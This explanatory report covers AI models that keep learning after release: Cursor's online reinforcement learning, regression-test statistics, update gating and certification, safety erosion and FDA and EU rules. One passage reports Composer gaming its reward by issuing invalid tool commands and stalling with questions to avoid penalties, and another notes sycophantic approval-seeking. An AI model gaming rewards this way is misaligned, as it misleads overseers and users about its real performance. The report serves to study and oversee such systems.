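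Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, already trains models on its users' behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe this for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers either accept a suggestion or reject it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

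0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor could release a new version and collect data for the next training step in one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, programmers would have accepted about the same number of suggestions, with fewer interruptions.

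By March 2026, Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, and updates all the weights. Before release, Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, using its own CursorBench among other tests. Comparisons between groups of users showed that the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and the post does not give the underlying rates or report whether the model lost any abilities that the pre-release tests don't cover.

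Users are less likely to keep a model's edit in their code out of politeness than to thank it for that reason. Kongsilp makes a similar argument for learning from purchases, returns and cancellations, which may also reveal mistakes that a user missed at first. But a model can exploit rewards based on behaviour too. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it was not penalised for code it did not write. Through monitoring, Jackson and colleagues noticed that the number of edits was falling, and they changed the reward in both cases.

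Cursor's regression tests give it some evidence that doesn't come from user approval, but a developer could easily leave such tests out. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a demonstration of similar training for a coding assistant, recommends releasing a new model if users accept its suggestions more often than the old one's. Because acceptance is also the training reward, a model that had learned an undesirable way to get users to accept its suggestions would pass this check, much as the GPT-4o update pleased the people who tried it before its release.

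## How is a model that keeps changing tested?

Cursor can test each new version of Composer before release because all its users share that version. But a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If the weights change, somebody has to run the test again or show that the change was too small to matter.

A model that learns separately for each user needs much more testing. If an assistant trains an adapter every night for each of its 10,000 users, it becomes 10,000 different models, and testing each one on 1,000 questions would take 10 million answers a day. A model that takes gradient steps while it reads is even harder to test, because its new weights exist only until the document ends. Developers can try the update rule on sample documents, but they can't test the exact weights that will answer a particular user.

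### Snapshot, test, then commit or roll back

Developers can manage lasting updates much as software engineers manage changes to a program:

1. They save a snapshot of the current weights or adapter, with a record of the data used to train it.
2. They train a copy, the candidate, while users continue with the old version.
3. They run a regression test to see whether the candidate has lost anything the old version could do.
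4. If the candidate passes, they commit it, which means that it becomes the current version. If it fails, they discard it.
5. They monitor the new version in use and roll back to an earlier snapshot if a problem appears later.

Snapshots of adapters take up little storage. A set of 100 rank-8 adapters of the size described earlier has about 6.5 million numbers and takes up 13 megabytes at two bytes per number. A full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. Keeping 30 nightly snapshots for each of 1,000 users would take about 390 gigabytes for adapters and 420 terabytes for full copies.

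A rollback restores the weights but can't undo what the model did before it. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, for example, users had already received the model's advice. A rollback also removes good updates. Developers who kept the training records can recover these by retraining from the snapshot without the bad examples, but they must first identify those examples. The cycle also catches only the damage that the test measures, which is why a regression test on unrelated subjects failed to filter out lies in the experiment described earlier.

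### How many questions a regression test needs

A model's score on a test varies with the choice of questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a true accuracy p and n independent questions,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With an accuracy of 95% and 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the developers know that the old version's accuracy is 95%, and the candidate scores 93%. The drop is only 1.3 standard errors, and an undamaged model would score that low or lower about one time in eight, so 200 questions are too few to distinguish a 2-point drop from chance.

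To make a drop equal to three standard errors, the developers need

n = 9 × p × (1 − p) / drop²

| Drop from 95% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 171 |
| 2 points | 1,069 |
| 1 point | 4,275 |
| 0.5 points | 17,100 |

The limit is three standard errors because a model that keeps learning is tested many times. With a limit of two, a harmless update would fail about 2.3% of the time, so 100 harmless updates would cause about two false alarms. With three, the chance of any false alarm in 100 harmless updates is about one in eight.

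A test of about 1,070 questions is large enough to make a 2-point drop in the score convincing, but it won't catch every candidate that has become 2 points worse. If the developers reject candidates that score below 93%, a candidate whose true accuracy is 93% will pass about half the time. Raising the limit to 94% would catch nearly all such candidates, but keeping false alarms equally rare would take about 4,300 questions.

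The calculation also treats the old version's accuracy as known. If developers must estimate it from a different set of questions, they need at least twice as many in each set. Giving both versions the same questions is usually better, because then only the answers that change matter. If an update has no overall effect, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the net gain or loss is typically about the square root of the number of changes. The next table shows two updates that each lower a score on 200 questions by 2 points.

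| Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Net loss | Typical size by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

At the same rates of change, a ratio of three would require 450 questions for the first update and 1,575 for the second. An update that changes few answers is therefore easier to test, as well as less likely to do harm.

### STABLE: a budget for forgetting

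Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added a third option to accepting or rejecting an update, which is to weaken it. They built on SEAL, a system in which a language model proposes its own edits. Each edit is a LoRA adapter, and a gate tests it before the system merges it into the model. The user chooses one of three measures of forgetting:

- **Exact match** is the fall in the share of test questions that the model answers correctly, as judged by another language model.
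- **Bits** is the rise in the average surprise of the model at its own answers. A rise of 0.08 bits per token means that the model is about 95% as confident as before.
- **KL divergence** is the measure described earlier, taken here between the model without the adapter and the model with it.

If forgetting is within the budget, the gate accepts the adapter at full strength. Otherwise it searches for the largest fraction of that strength that stays within the budget, and rejects the edit if even a tenth exceeds it. Suppose the budget is a 7% fall in accuracy, and the full adapter causes a 12% fall. If forgetting grows in proportion to the adapter's strength, the gate's five trials are at 0.55, 0.775, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.58. The first and last pass, so the gate merges the adapter at 0.58 of its strength. Scaling down the adapter reduces the damage but also weakens the new knowledge, and a correction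 at little more than half strength might leave the old answer more likely than the new one.

Hoy and Celik tested the gates on Qwen2.5-7B in 12 runs of eight edits each. They used the questions from earlier edits to test for forgetting, so the first edit in each run could not be checked for it. The table gives average accuracy on questions about the eight edits, before the first edit and after the last. The last column covers the second through eighth edits in all 12 runs.

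| Measure and budget | Unedited model | After eight edits | Accepted / weakened / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 7% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 43 / 41 / 0 |
| Exact match, 10% | 33.7% | 37.8% | 51 / 33 / 0 |
| Bits, 0.08 | 32.2% | 34.9% | 34 / 50 / 0 |
| Bits, 0.06 | 33.3% | 35.1% | 23 / 59 / 2 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 | 32.6% | 34.5% | 60 / 15 / 9 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 | 32.0% | 29.5% | 42 / 25 / 17 |

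The best result was an average gain of 5 points per edit over eight edits, which the paper adds up and describes as a cumulative improvement of 40%. The accuracy for each edit had a standard error of roughly 5 to 10 points, so the ranking of the gates is uncertain. With the strictest KL budget, the model ended up worse than if it had learned nothing.

The study also has no run without a gate, so it shows that a gated model can gain a little from eight edits, but not how much the gate helped. The tests covered only earlier edits, so they would have missed damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. On the bits measure, a model that becomes more confident in wrong answers scores as having forgotten nothing.

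### Small accepted losses add up

Losses can add up even when each update stays within a set limit. If every update preserves 99.5% of the answers that were right before it, and the model never relearns the ones it loses, 95% of the original right answers remain after ten updates, 61% after 100 and 16% after a year of daily updates. Each update loses about half a percentage point, which a test of 1,000 questions would usually miss.

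Hoy and Celik's results show the same problem on a small scale. Each edit had a KL budget of 0.7 bits per token, but the final model had moved 1.56 bits from the original, more than twice that budget. Some of this movement may come from the first edit, which the gate did not weaken.

Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, describe an unrelated method with the same name and report how low accuracy can fall when drift is unchecked. They trained a LoRA adapter on a long series of image-classification tasks. With ordinary training, final accuracy across all classes was 0.7% after 100 tasks from one dataset, and 1.3% after 50 tasks from each of two others. In a separate experiment with CLIP, an adapter reached 64% after ordinary training on only ten tasks. The type of adapter also mattered, since ordinary training reached 68% after 100 tasks when the researchers trained a set of prompt-like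 inputs instead of LoRA.

One method sets a limit on how far the weights should move from their values at the end of the previous task. If they exceed it, a penalty pulls them back, growing stronger until they are within the limit. The penalty then weakens so that the model can learn. This raised a LoRA adapter's accuracy after 100 tasks from 0.7% to 73%, compared with 80% for an adapter trained on all the tasks at once.

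The justification is a short proof. If moving the weights by a distance d changes any class's score by at most C × d, the right class's lead over a rival shrinks by at most 2 × C × d, because the right class can lose C × d while the rival gains as much. If C is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, no move shorter than 0.3 can change the answer. But Li and colleagues restart the distance measurement at the end of each task, so the guarantee covers only one task at a time. Their adapter still lost about 10 points on earlier classes over the 100 tasks.

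Developers would detect gradual losses if they compared every candidate with a fixed release as well as with the previous version. Four losses of half a point would then appear as one loss of 2 points. The developers would have to keep the expected answers up to date, or the test would count a correct new address as forgetting.

### Certifying updates in advance

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to check updates before they are made. The method finds a region around the model's current weights and proves that every set of weights inside it keeps a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. An update that stays inside the region needs no new test for that task, whatever data or training method produced it.

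In practice, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The program works out which outputs the box allows by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, the network with two weights from the start of this report outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). If the first weight can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0.9 to 1.1, the output must lie between 1.7 and 2.3.

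In a classifier, every class has such a range of scores. If the right class's lowest score is above the highest score of every other class, no weights in the box can get that example wrong. If the ranges overlap, the program counts the example as wrong, although the network might always get it right. The share of examples that pass is the certified accuracy. The method then has three steps:

1. After the network learns a task, the program enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping the certified accuracy above a chosen minimum.
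2. As the network trains on the next task, the program moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit.
3. The program computes a box for the new task and keeps only the part that overlaps with the earlier boxes.

This protection can keep a network from learning much that is new. In one test with handwritten digits, a network confined to its first box scored only 20% on the second task. Its score rose to 73% when the researchers froze 82.5% of the weights, using some data from the second task to choose which ones to leave free. Developers seldom have such data in advance, and without it the best average score was 39%.

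The guarantee also depends on how many examples the program checks. To claim a certain accuracy for new examples of the same kind, with confidence 1 − β, the developers must subtract a margin from the certified accuracy:

margin = √(ln(1/β) / (2n))

With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.8 points, so a certified accuracy of 90% supports a claim of about 85%.

The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified as a whole had two small convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, and one final layer. With ResNet-18, a larger image network, they certified only the classifier at the end. In their language experiments, they froze embedding models from OpenAI and other companies and certified only a single layer that sorted the models' output, for example into hate speech and other text. The method has difficulty with deep networks because the ranges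 get wider at each layer, and the limits on the early layers must then be so tight that those layers hardly change.

The certificate does not cover the new material. A small network could learn a false address without leaving its box, as long as its accuracy on the earlier task held up. The certificate covers average accuracy, so individual answers can still change, and it applies only to the kinds of input in the earlier task. The researchers suggest using the method to protect a model's safety behaviour, but their experiments certified only accuracy.

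### Safety behaviour and frozen weights

An update can damage a model's safety as well as its accuracy. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that test-time training can weaken the safety behaviour a model learned before release. They argue that safety tests should measure how well this behaviour survives changes to the model's weights.

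Much research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, assumes that a model's weights stay fixed after release. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, search for failures and release it when they are satisfied. They have tested only one set of weights, so their results go out of date when the model learns after release.

Learning could also change how a model applies a trained rule. For example, a rule against helping with fraud depends on what the model counts as fraud. If later learning narrows that category, the model might help with a scheme it would once have refused, even though nobody trained it to drop the rule.

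Even with frozen weights, a model that has a memory file or a document search can act differently from one day to the next, as the banking agents did. But a stored note is easier to inspect and undo than a gradient step.

Another approach is to keep the weights frozen between releases, as Cursor does, and to test each shared update before anyone uses it. Existing safety tests still work if the developer repeats them for every version, but the model can't learn separately for each user. For a product that doesn't need personal learning, this approach seems the safest choice at present.

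If a model must learn individually, developers can confine the changes to an adapter that they can switch off, and monitor the model's behaviour in use. A small adapter can still do harm. In the trivia experiment described earlier, LoRA caused a large loss of general knowledge.

Developers can also test the learning process instead of a single result. They would run many copies through simulated months with honest and hostile users, and test each copy along the way. One copy is not enough, since Kongsilp's shopping agents had the same starting weights and the same judge but ended up with very different scores. Even if none of 60 simulated copies failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. The result would also depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones.

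### Rules for systems that learn after release

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers generally need a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets them submit a predetermined change control plan instead. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

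- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with the pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

This FDA guidance covers devices that update themselves automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The FDA says these devices add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, it will probably need a new authorisation.

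The law also provides some protection against gradual decline. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. A changed version can become the new reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

The guidance is not binding. The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts. The National Law Review dates it to 18 August 2025.

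The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

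Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. Kongsilp's agent, which trained on its own mistaken judgements, shows how such a loop can develop.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, in force since 27 July, had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classifies by use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

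Both sets of rules suit learning that a provider can describe beforehand. The maker of a model that reads medical scans could plan to retrain it each month on confirmed diagnoses and release each new version only if it passes a fixed test. An assistant that learns whatever its users teach it is harder to plan for this way, because its provider can't list the changes in advance. The provider could at most specify limits on the learning, such as which weights may change, which tests an update must pass and when an update will be rolled back.
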